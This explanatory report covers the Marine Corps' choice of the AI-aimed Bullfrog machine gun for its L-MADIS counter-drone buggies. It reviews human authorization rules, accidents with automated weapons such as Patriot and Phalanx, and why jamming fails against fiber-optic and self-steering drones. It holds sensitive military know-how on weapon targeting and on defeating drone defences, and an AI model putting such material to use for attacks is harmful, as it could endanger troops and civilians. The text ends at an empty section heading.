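# The US Marine Corps' selection of the AI-aimed Bullfrog machine gun for its L-MADIS air defense system

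## What the Marine Corps selected, and the terms needed to follow it

On 20 July 2026 Allen Control Systems (ACS), a defense technology company in Austin, Texas, announced that the US Marine Corps had selected its Bullfrog for the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System (L-MADIS), a counter-drone system mounted on two light all-terrain vehicles. Bullfrog is a turret that uses cameras and AI software to find a drone, follow it and aim a machine gun at it. The Marines are acquiring it through a prototype Other Transaction Agreement, a flexible contract for building and testing a prototype outside the usual procurement rules. Technology reporters objected that a weapon sold for use against drones can also aim at people. TechSpot pointed to company footage in which the turret switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground. ACS confirmed that Bullfrog can identify and target people,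 but said it cannot engage them without human oversight.

L-MADIS belongs to the Marine Corps' Ground Based Air Defense program, which also buys the heavier MADIS, carried on two armored Joint Light Tactical Vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026), the selected version of Bullfrog is built around the M240, a belt-fed 7.62 mm machine gun that American troops have used for decades. The mount and the software that points the gun are new.

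### Weapon stations, remote and self-aiming

A weapon station is a powered mount that aims and fires a gun without a person holding it. Motors turn and tilt the weapon, and a camera beside the barrel shows what it is pointing at. The usual kind is the remotely controlled weapon station, where a gunner watches the picture on a screen and steers the gun with a hand controller, so nobody has to stand behind it in an open hatch. Kongsberg (2026), the Norwegian maker of a widely used American model called CROWS, advertises that the gunner can work from a safe position inside the vehicle, from a control room, or over a wireless link to an unmanned vehicle.

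A remotely controlled gun can automate some of the gunner's work. Kongsberg's product sheet lists "Lock-on-Target/Target Tracking", which keeps the gun on an object once the gunner has chosen it, and automatic correction of the lead angle. Lead is how far ahead of a moving target a gun must point. A 7.62 mm bullet takes a little over half a second to travel 400 meters, and a drone crossing at 20 meters a second moves more than 10 meters in that time, so a gunner who aims at the drone itself will miss.

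Bullfrog differs from a station like CROWS mostly in how it finds and aims at a target. A CROWS gunner normally searches for the target and puts the sight on it, while Bullfrog's software does both. According to TechSpot, the software detects, identifies and tracks a target before presenting it to an operator for approval. Mathews (2025), who toured the company's showroom for *Fortune*, also reported that software identifies the drone and aims, and a human shoots. The difference is smaller than the words "remote" and "autonomous" suggest. A photo caption by the defense publisher Janes in Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls Bullfrog an "automated remote weapon station", which is probably more accurate than either word alone.

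### What counts as a drone, and how to stop one

The US military sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. ACS says Bullfrog can engage the lowest three, and weight is enough to tell those apart.

| Group | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 pounds | Raven, a reconnaissance drone that a soldier throws into the air by hand |
| 2 | 21 to 55 pounds | ScanEagle, a long-endurance surveillance drone that takes off from a catapult |
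| 3 | More than 55 and less than 1,320 pounds | Shahed-136, the Iranian attack drone that flies into its target and explodes |

Most of the small quadcopters that hobbyists fly and soldiers arm with explosives fall into Group 1. When a company says that its weapon stops "drones", the size of those drones matters. A Shahed weighs about a hundred times as much as a Raven, and a bullet that wrecks a plastic quadcopter may pass through a larger airframe without bringing it down.

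A defender can stop any of these drones electronically or kinetically. Electronic defeat means jamming or disrupting the radio link between the drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals it navigates by. Kinetic defeat means hitting the drone with an object such as a bullet, a missile or another drone. To protect its bases, the U.S. Marine Corps uses a quadcopter called Anvil, which follows a Group 1 or Group 2 drone by itself and intercepts it when an operator gives the command.

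Military Times reported that L-MADIS relies heavily on electronic warfare. Jamming costs little to repeat and uses no ammunition, but it needs a signal to disrupt, so it may do nothing against a drone that flies without a radio link. Eric B writes in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* that the gun's job on L-MADIS is to shoot the drones the jammer cannot stop.

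### One attack, from detection to firing

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps to Deploy Counter-Drone Systems Across Units in 2025* (2025) describes adversaries using cheap small drones for reconnaissance, surveillance and attack. Suppose a squad of Marines is on patrol with an L-MADIS pair close behind, and one of the vehicles carries Bullfrog. A quadcopter carrying an explosive charge comes over a ridge 1,200 meters away and flies straight at the squad at 20 meters a second. It steers by its own camera, so the jammer has no effect. It will reach the squad in one minute. For the first 20 seconds it is more than 800 meters away, beyond the maximum effective range that ACS gives for the M240 version, so the gun is useful only for the remaining 40 seconds.

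The steps in that minute, from noticing a target to shooting at it, are called the engagement sequence. People divide it in different ways, but this report uses six steps: detect, identify, track, aim, authorize and fire.

Detection means noticing that something is in the sky. A Marine can do it by eye or ear, though not reliably at 1,200 meters with an engine running nearby. Radar can also do it, as can software that searches camera images for a moving speck. Bullfrog depends on cameras, a form of passive sensing, so it emits no signal for an enemy to pick up.

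Identification means determining whether an object is a drone and, if so, whose it is. Image-recognition software can often tell a drone from a bird. It is much harder to tell from an image whose drone it is, since both sides in a war may fly the same commercial quadcopter. A Marine can radio a neighboring unit to ask whether it has anything in the air. Software could use the same information, but only if someone supplies it and keeps it up to date.

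Tracking means following the object as it moves and measuring where it is going. A gunner can do this by holding a crosshair on the target, and software already does it in ordinary remotely controlled weapon stations.

Aiming also requires predicting where the drone will be when the bullets arrive and pointing the gun there. Machine gunners have long done this by watching their tracer rounds and correcting their aim. It is very difficult against a drone the size of a dinner tray that can swerve, and this is the step where a computer and a fast motor have the clearest advantage over a human gunner.

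Authorization is the decision that a particular object may be shot. A Marine can make it by looking at the screen and pressing a button. Software could also make it, and this step would be easier to automate than any of the others. A rule that authorizes fire on anything classified as a drone within 800 meters would take a few lines of code. A person keeps this step only if the designers built the weapon that way or the unit has orders to use it that way.

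The button may fire a burst at once, or it may clear the software to fire when the aim is good. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lets software handle the "timing of when to fire" even in a weapon whose targets an operator must select. The M240 version fires up to 850 rounds a minute, about 14 a second, so nobody approves bullets one at a time. When TechSpot writes that a person authorizes "each shot", it probably means each burst or each target.

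### Three degrees of human control

The same turret, cameras and gun can run under three arrangements that differ in the authorization step. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if the Marine at the screen does nothing for those 40 seconds.

Under operator authorization, the gun cannot fire until a person approves the target, so without approval it follows the quadcopter all the way in and never shoots. This is commonly called "human in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates it with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

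The word "groups" lets the Marine use one decision to approve, say, four quadcopters that arrive together, because the directive counts a particular flight of aircraft as a specific target group. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of aircraft, does not count as a specific group, so if the Marine approved any quadcopter that appeared that afternoon, the weapon would no longer be semi-autonomous.

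Under operator supervision, the gun opens fire when the quadcopter comes within range unless the Marine stops it. This arrangement is called "human on the loop". The Pentagon's term is operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and its definition requires that the operator be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the Marine does nothing, the gun fires, whereas under operator authorization it would not. A distracted Marine is therefore better off with supervision if the quadcopter is hostile, but if it belongs to the platoon on the other side of the ridge, the gun shoots down a friendly drone. A one-second burst also leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop it.

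In a fully autonomous engagement, the Marines switch the system on, and it then selects and fires at targets without needing anyone at the screen. Weapons that work this way may already be in use. Just Security cites the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source.

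The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This covers both fully autonomous operation and operator supervision, because a supervised gun needs no further input before it fires. A gun is therefore an autonomous weapon under Pentagon policy even if a Marine watches it the whole time, ready to stop it. These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

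### What a company means by "autonomous"

ACS says that a person must give the final confirmation, called operator authorization, before Bullfrog fires. Yet in its July announcement, ACS calls Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system", a term the Pentagon reserves for weapons that need no such confirmation. In the same announcement, it also calls the product an "autonomous weapon station" and a "robotic weapon station". The company seems to use "autonomous" to mean that Bullfrog's software finds, follows and aims at targets, not necessarily that the weapon fires by itself.

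ACS is not unusual in this. Just Security remarks that defense contractors will often describe their products "in whatever terms win procurement contracts", and gives an example similar to Bullfrog's. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which is supervision. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call when an Altius finds a possible target, which is authorization. The drones could plausibly do more on their own than the people running them allow.

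For the same reason, a company's assurance that a person approves every target describes how the weapon is set up and used, but does not by itself establish what the weapon could do under other settings. Eric B writes that Bullfrog has "autonomous or semi-autonomous modes" and, in the same sentence, that a human operator authorizes every engagement. Under the Pentagon's definitions, these statements conflict unless "autonomous" refers only to the steps before authorization. American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes say it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists this supposed requirement among the myths about the directive.

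## Automatic guns before Bullfrog, 1980 to 2018

Weapons that go off without a person deciding to fire are older than computers. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* cites landmines, which came into wide use during the American Civil War. Guns that could fire on their own came later because they also have to be aimed. The first gun in regular service to run the whole engagement sequence by itself was probably Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that the US Navy began fitting to its warships in 1980.

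### Phalanx at sea and on land

Phalanx, a six-barreled 20 mm gun on a fast-swiveling base, is the last defense against a missile that has got past the ship's other defenses. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, reported in 2019 that the gun uses two radars. One searches constantly, and the gun opens fire when an object's movement matches a pattern in a library of threats. The other follows the outgoing bullets so the computer can correct the aim while the gun fires 75 a second.

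The computer uses a fairly crude test for threats. It checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. It doesn't send a radio query to find out whether an aircraft is friendly. If the object passes the test, the gun either fires on its own at about 2 kilometers or recommends firing and waits for the operator, depending on how the crew has set it.

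Navies accepted this mostly because sailors had so little time to react. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 meters a second. Phalanx's tracking radar takes over at roughly 8 kilometers, about 27 seconds before impact, and the gun fires only in the last seven seconds or so. A sailor could press a button in that time but could not check much first. Automatic fire is also less risky at sea, because few things other than missiles approach a warship at missile speed, and bullets that miss usually fall in the water. Long use also made officers comfortable with the idea. Rear Admiral David Hahn, who then ran the Office of Naval Research, told the Center that newer military AI was "just a different form" of the automation he had worked with on a nuclear submarine.

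Phalanx guns have also hit friendly ships and aircraft. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell, and the rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima. During the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on USS Jarrett locked onto a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and hit the battleship Missouri with four rounds, but nobody was hurt. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The two aviators ejected safely, and investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the plane was clear.

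Leaving the gun off is also dangerous. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew expected no attack and had left its Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

In 2004 the US Army asked for a defense against the rockets and mortar shells that were landing on its bases in Iraq. The resulting system, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), was a Phalanx mounted on a trailer with its own generator. It reached Iraq in 2005. The gun is well suited to stopping mortar shells because radar can pick them out by their speed and arc. Rounds that miss over Baghdad come down on a city, so the land version fires shells that destroy themselves in the air.

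### A sentry gun that looks for people

Unlike Phalanx, which detects fast objects, the South Korean SGR-A1 detects people. It was designed to take over guard duty from soldiers along the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin and Korea University began developing it with government money in 2003 and had prototypes by 2006. It combines surveillance cameras, tracking software, a machine gun and voice recognition, so it can challenge someone for a password.

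Nobody is supposed to walk in the zone without permission, so a human shape there is already suspicious. At a busy checkpoint, where people are expected, the same software would have very little basis for identifying a threat.

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without human approval. Samsung Techwin said in 2010 that it cannot. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University, writing for the US Navy in 2008, described an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision. Both accounts could be right if the gun has such a mode and the South Korean army does not use it. The SGR-A1 shows that a company could build a people-detecting gun twenty years ago, but South Korea keeps the project secret, including how many guns it has deployed, so there is little evidence of how well such a gun works.

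### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot fires missiles rather than bullets, but it is probably the best-documented case of soldiers running a highly automated air defense weapon in a war. The operator authorizes engagements in semi-automatic mode and supervises the system in automatic mode. In his first-hand account *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for over 35 years, describes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person could influence the software.

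During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three aviators died. The paper grew out of an assessment that the Army's air defense commander requested.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the plane descended, the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defense,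 as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

Faulty or missing equipment was part of the cause. The Tornado's transponder had failed, most likily through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by relayed radio and had a poor picture of what else was flying. The British inquiry also thought the software's definition of "anti-radiation missile" was too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq actually had. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, according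 to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry is more useful here because it also examined why a failed transponder was enough to cause two deaths.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted to check targets again before Patriot fired, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, electromagnetic interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, the system fires if it has a target and a launcher is ready. The missile flew toward the false track, switched on its own seeker and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to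 his aircraft carrier.

In this account, the radar and software created a target out of interference, and the tactical director either did not know or did not remember what the order would set off. It describes no mechanical breakdown. The official version is less detailed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports only Central Command's finding that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. Central Command took more than 20 months to release even that, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considers unfair because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had taught them.

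The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy one. With that many friendly aircraft in the air, even a system that very rarely errs is likely to hit one eventually. Yet Patriot's operating procedure, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, was "largely automatic". The board also found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and recommended giving operators more control.

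Giving operators more control does not help much if they accept whatever the screen shows. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Hawley blames it for part of what happened in 2003. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the warnings were never included in training. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The British summary says the crew that shot down the Tornado considered the target and chose to launch, so having a human make the decision did not prevent the mistake.

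The Army later added such incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley was still concerned in 2017 because similar errors kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script, and because he doubted that people could reliably supervise a machine that is right nearly all the time. The general who commissioned the Army's assessment had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

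### The Lohatla accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon Mk V, a twin-barreled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun with computerized controls, killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The accident soon became known as a case of a robot killing people. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) carried a report that a "wildly swinging" computerized gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility that a software glitch was to blame.

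The defense minister gave parliament a quite different account. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, firing at ground targets. The crews had set them to manual, sighting each gun on its target and then clamping the barrel in position. The gun at the right end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, along the line of soldiers, and one barrel fired a short burst.

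It is unclear how short the burst was. Lekota said the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine rounds a second, so neither figure fits well, but both are far below the hundreds of shells in the early reports.

A board of inquiry led by a retired general found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the connection had broken between a gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both cleared the software and found no human negligence.

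Not everyone agreed about the negligence. Richard Young, who ran a South African defense technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun apparently lacked its end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. If Young was right, somebody had omitted a basic precaution. The government had also not published the board's full report when the minister announced its findings, so outsiders could not check them. Nothing in the official account suggests that software selected a target or that the soldiers were relying on it to do so; they were relying on a clamp and a gearbox. Bullfrog also has motors that turn a loaded gun near friendly troops, and good target recognition would not stop a mount with a broken drive.

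### What is different about Bullfrog

Phalanx can ignore most objects because they move too slowly, but Bullfrog can't rely on speed to pick out drones. A quadcopter flying at 20 meters a second is about as fast as a car on a main road, and many birds can match it. Bullfrog's software therefore has to recognize a drone by how it looks to a camera, using patterns learned from example images instead of a few written rules about speed and direction. Investigators can read a written rule and find it too broad, as the British inquiry did with Patriot's. Learned patterns are harder to inspect, and they can fail in odd ways. In a 2018 experiment that the Center for Public Integrity describes, researchers put small black-and-white stickers on stop signs, and image-recognition software failed to recognize the signs 85 percent of the time.

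Bullfrog's gun, the M240, is also much smaller than Phalanx's 20 mm cannon. It fires rifle-caliber bullets at about a fifth of the rate, so a mistaken burst does less damage. But unlike the land-based Phalanx's shells, the bullets do not self-destruct in the air, and one that misses can fly more than 3 kilometers.

Where those bullets land depends on where the gun is. A warship usually has open water around it, and C-RAM defends a fixed base whose surroundings its crew can study for months. L-MADIS is light enough to travel with a patrol, so the people near the gun and behind its target change as it moves. Some will be Marines, and in a town many may be civilians.

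## L-MADIS and the limits of jamming, 2019 to 2025

L-MADIS is small because Marines who fly ashore from a ship can bring only what fits in their aircraft. A crew of four operates its two buggies. In *13th MEU Enhances c-UAS Capabilities with the LMADIS*, Virtue (2026) writes that the crew of one vehicle handles command and control and directs the other to carry out electronic attacks. The main users are Marine Expeditionary Units, forces of roughly 2,000 Marines who deploy aboard Navy ships. According to Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps' *PM Ground Based Air Defense*, the crews also help defend the ships at sea.

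### How a crew jams a drone

The crew detects drones mainly with a radio receiver and a radar. The receiver, called Skyview, picks up signals between a drone and its pilot at up to 3,000 meters. Depending on the frequency, it can also indicate the drone's size group and which jamming signal to use. The radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it can follow a drone that transmits nothing. Its four panels cover the full circle around the vehicle. For an earlier model, the RPS-42, GlobalSecurity's *Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System [LMADIS]* repeats the manufacturer's claim of a range of up to 10 kilometers against Group 1 and 2 drones. Hills and buildings would shorten that range.

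The crew uses a stabilized camera to see what the radar has found, with an infrared channel for use at night. One of the two vehicles also has equipment for telling friend from foe, according to Seck in *Marines want $200M for powerful drone-killing machines*. That helps with helicopters, but few small drones carry a transponder that could answer. The Marine Corps was working on this problem in April 2025, when Lieutenant General Eric Austin testified to a House subcommittee. His *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS* (2025) describes plans for portable counter-drone equipment that would use the known positions of friendly small drones, so that Marines would shoot down fewer of their own drones.

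If the crew decides that the drone is hostile, it switches on a jammer that transmits on the pilot's frequencies. The jammer's signal only has to be strong enough at the drone's antenna to drown out the pilot's, so the jammer doesn't need to break any codes.

Jamming tends to get easier as a drone flies away from its pilot and toward the jammer, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 4 kilometers from the drone, the jammer is 1 kilometer from it, and both transmit with equal power through similar antennas, the jammer's signal arrives 16 times as strong as the pilot's.

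A jammed drone's response to losing its connection depends on how its maker programmed it. According to a U.S. Marine Corps article, it may fly back to its launch point or hover until its battery dies. It may also crash. A jammer can affect several drones at once if they use the same frequencies, without bullets falling on the people below.

### From an urgent purchase to a permanent program

L-MADIS predates 2019, the year the program office says the Marine Corps developed it. That date appears in Seapower's *L-MADIS Fielding Enhances 1st LAAD Battalion’s Counter-UAS Capabilities* (2026), which covers a delivery to Hawaii in September 2026. Marine Corps Times' *The Corps just slapped a counter-drone system on an MRZR all-terrain vehicle* (2018) describes a pair that had recently taken part in an exercise in Djibouti. In Marine Corps Gazette's *Marine Corps Groundbased Air Defense* (2022),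 David Lobik, the program's deputy manager, dates the first deployment to 2017.

The Marines bought these early systems through an urgent-needs process, which gets equipment to US troops faster than normal purchasing. Small drones had become a problem in Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State fighters used commercial quadcopters to drop hand grenades.

L-MADIS became widely known on 18 July 2019, when the amphibious assault ship USS Boxer sailed through the Strait of Hormuz with one of the buggies on its flight deck. An Iranian fixed-wing drone came within about 1,000 yards, and its operator ignored radio warnings. President Trump announced that the ship had destroyed the drone, while the Pentagon said only that the ship had taken "defensive action". Seapower's *Iranian Drone Downed by Marine Corps Electronic Attack System* credits the buggy's jammer with downing the drone, rather than the ship's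 missiles or guns.

A few days later US Central Command said that Boxer had engaged two drones. *Marines may have bagged a second Iranian drone* (Schogol, 2019) quotes its spokesman as saying that the Americans had seen one crash into the water but had not seen the other come down. Iran's armed forces denied losing any and said all their drones had returned to base.

Jamming often leaves doubt like that about the second drone, because a drone that disappears from view may have crashed or flown home. In 2022, Lobik, who helped run the program, was still citing "media reports" for the Boxer shootdown.

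Seapower's 2019 article also lists a "direct-fire weapon" (a gun) among the equipment on the Boxer vehicle. This is probably a mix-up with the heavier MADIS, which fits the description. Lobik's list for L-MADIS includes a radar, a jammer and a camera, but no gun. The War Zone's *Marine Anti-Drone Buggies On USS Boxer Knocked Down “Threatening” Iranian Drone (Updated)* (2019) names the shoulder-fired Stinger missile as the Marines' fallback against a drone that kept approaching.

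By the spring of 2022 the Marine Corps had made L-MADIS a permanent program, with its own budget and an upgraded design. The Corps' budget request for 2024 included $23 million for five systems, or $4.6 million each, compared with about $10 million for each MADIS. Deliveries took longer than planned. The program manager told Janes that fielding could begin as early as December 2024, but in April 2025 Austin said the initial capability would come in the last quarter of 2025. Austin said the Corps would buy 21 systems in total. In a request to radar makers in autumn 2025, Marine Corps Systems Command said it expected the full capability in 2028.

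The upgraded L-MADIS also has a new vehicle. Polaris, which makes the vehicle, told Shephard for *Polaris adds remote weapon station to MRZR Alpha light vehicle* that L-MADIS had used the MRZR D and now uses the MRZR Alpha. According to Polaris, the Ultra-Light Tactical Vehicle (ULTV) is the Marine Corps' version of the Alpha. Reports from 2026 disagree about which vehicle carries the system, but mostly because they use different names. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, names the ULTV, while others name the MRZR, which could mean either model.

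### Drones that a jammer cannot cut off

In October 2022 Marines tested L-MADIS at an airfield in North Carolina. *Drone Destroyer* (Cortez, 2022) quotes one of the gunners, Staff Sergeant Dustin Yonkings, who said that commercial drones kept evolving but that "the required frequencies used to pilot any drone" would not change. That was a reasonable assumption in 2022, but within about two years Russian and Ukrainian troops were flying drones that needed no radio frequency.

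Many of these are fiber-optic drones. The drone carries a spool of glass fiber, roughly as thin as fishing line, that unwinds as it flies. The pilot's commands travel along the fiber as pulses of light, and the camera picture comes back the same way. Radio noise doesn't affect light inside the fiber, so the pilot keeps control and a clear picture until the drone hits. The L-MADIS crew also loses one of its warnings, because Skyview has no transmission to pick up. The system's radar and camera can still help the crew find the drone, but they can't stop it.

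The fiber has drawbacks for the attacker too. The spool takes up weight that could go to explosives or a larger battery, and the line can snag on a tree or break. Even so, Russian units used these drones heavily in the Kursk region from 2024, attacking the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops there. By 2025 both armies were flying them in large numbers, often 10 kilometers or more. At that range a patrol has little chance of stopping the attack by finding the pilot.

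Other drones use a radio link for most of the flight, while the pilot steers toward the target and marks it on the screen. Software then compares each new camera image with the last one, keeps the target in the center and flies the drone into it. Jamming works only until the pilot marks the target. If the pilot can do this from 1,000 meters away and the jammer's effective range is 800, the crew will break a link the drone no longer needs. The V2U, the Russian drone that can reportedly choose its own target, might not need a pilot's link at any stage.

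A drone can also fly a route that its launch crew enters before takeoff, so nobody has to steer it. The basic Shahed-136 works this way and has no control link to cut. It does use satellite signals to correct its position, but they are so weak when they reach the drone that a defender can drown them out or imitate them. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the errors grow with time. A drone that loses the satellite signals 100 kilometers from a power station may miss it completely, but one that loses them in the last kilometer will barely drift, so a small jammer next to the target is not much use against this kind of drone.

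Jamming on a larger scale was still very useful to Ukraine in 2025. On the night of 8 July, Russia launched 728 Shahed-type drones and decoys. Ukraine's air force reported that it shot down 296 of them and that another 415 were jammed or disappeared from radar. The second figure overstates the effect of jamming because it includes cheap decoys that would have done little damage anyway. An L-MADIS crew also has only two buggies and perhaps a minute or two to respond, while Ukraine has jammers across the country and hours in which to use them.

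### What else the Marines could shoot with

Austin testified that an L-MADIS crew could use Stinger missiles against crewed aircraft and larger drones, and "non-kinetic means" against smaller drones. In practice that meant jamming, so the crew had no suitable weapon against a small drone that was controlled through a fiber-optic cable or steered itself.

Stinger was designed to follow the heat of an aircraft engine, and a small electric drone gives off much less heat. The military has upgraded the missile for use against small drones, but each missile costs far more than a typical quadcopter. Two buggies can also carry only a few missiles, so Stinger is poorly suited to defending against a large attack.

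MADIS already had guns. One of its two armored trucks carries a remotely controlled station with a 30 mm cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun and Stinger missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Marines Field First Production MADIS Mobile Air Defense*. Janes identifies the machine gun as an M240, the same weapon that Bullfrog aims. An early version of MADIS, mounted on a different armored truck, combined a jammer with a remotely controlled minigun, so the Marine Corps had long treated guns and jammers as complementary on its heavier vehicles.

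The first 13 production systems arrived in December 2024, and the Marine Corps plans to buy 190. *Rapid Innovation, Real-World Impact* (Vander Velde, 2025) describes a live-fire exercise in California in September 2025 that ended the training on the full-rate production version. It reports that the exercise "validated the system's performance", but does not give the number of hits or misses.

The Marines also wanted MADIS to reach drones farther away. They awarded $200 million contracts to two companies, Anduril and Invariant, as Defense Daily's *Marines To Add Anduril, Invariant Systems To MADIS Air Defense Platform* reports. Anduril is to supply a kinetic weapon for use against Group 1 and 2 drones. Invariant is to supply a launcher for the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), a laser-guided rocket, for use against drones in Group 3 and above. In his April 2025 testimony, Austin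 still listed attack drones and APKWS among future improvements to MADIS.

On 16 December 2025, members of an air defense battalion at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, fired at moving drones with SMARTSHOOTER, a rifle sight for Marines on foot, according to the II Marine Expeditionary Force (2025). The sight uses computer vision to recognize and follow a drone. The shooter locks on to the target and pulls the trigger, and the sight delays the shot until the rifle is pointing at the right spot. The Marine still has to aim by swinging the rifle after the drone, because the sight improves only the timing of the shot.

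The ranges and weights below are approximate, and a small or fast drone would reduce most of the ranges.

| Weapon | What carries it | Range | Drones it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MADIS jammer | Two ULTVs, each small enough to fit inside a transport helicopter | Varies with the pilot's distance from the drone | Small drones that depend on a radio link |
| Stinger | A Marine's shoulder (35 pounds) or a vehicle | Nearly 5 km | Larger drones, as well as crewed aircraft |
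| 30 mm cannon | MADIS, on armored trucks of more than 6 tons each | 2 km | Groups 1 to 3 |
| APKWS rocket | MADIS | 5 km | Group 3 and above |
| Anduril's weapon | MADIS | Not public | Groups 1 and 2 |
| SMARTSHOOTER | A rifle (the sight adds 2 to 3 pounds) | 250 m | Groups 1 and 2 |

If jamming had no effect on a small drone, a unit with MADIS beside it could shoot at the drone from a couple of kilometers away, but a unit with only L-MADIS had to wait until it was within rifle range. At 20 meters a second, a drone covers the last 250 meters in about 12 seconds, which leaves a Marine little time to find it through a sight, lock on and hit it.

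More MADIS trucks would not have solved this, since they are too heavy to go everywhere L-MADIS can. Austin acknowledged that the larger systems were too big and expensive to protect every formation. As an immediate response, the Marine Corps planned to field about 84 sets of equipment that a person can carry in fiscal year 2025, each with a radio detector, a handheld jammer and improved rifle sights. These would reach many more units, but a handheld jammer can't stop a fiber-optic drone either, and a radio detector won't pick one up.

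In April 2025 the program office also briefed industry on what it wanted next, including passive sensing and defenses against swarms. Passive sensors such as cameras would not reveal the vehicle's position as its radar does, and unlike a radio detector, cameras can find a drone that transmits no radio signals. The office still planned to use radar and looked for a new one later that year.

The Marine Corps had worried about drone swarms since at least 2018, when its commandant, General Robert Neller, called "swarming drones" the real future of enemy air attack. A jammer can handle many radio-controlled drones at once, but Marines have to shoot down drones that steer themselves one after another, so they need a weapon with plenty of ammunition.

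Anything the Marines added to L-MADIS also had to be light and use little electricity. The office's radar request allowed the radar alone up to 500 pounds and 5 kilowatts, and 5 kilowatts is the rated output of the high-power ULTV the program had chosen. An M240 weighs less than 30 pounds and infantry units already carry its ammunition, so the harder problem was hitting a small, moving drone with it from a buggy.

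## How Bullfrog finds, follows and hits a drone

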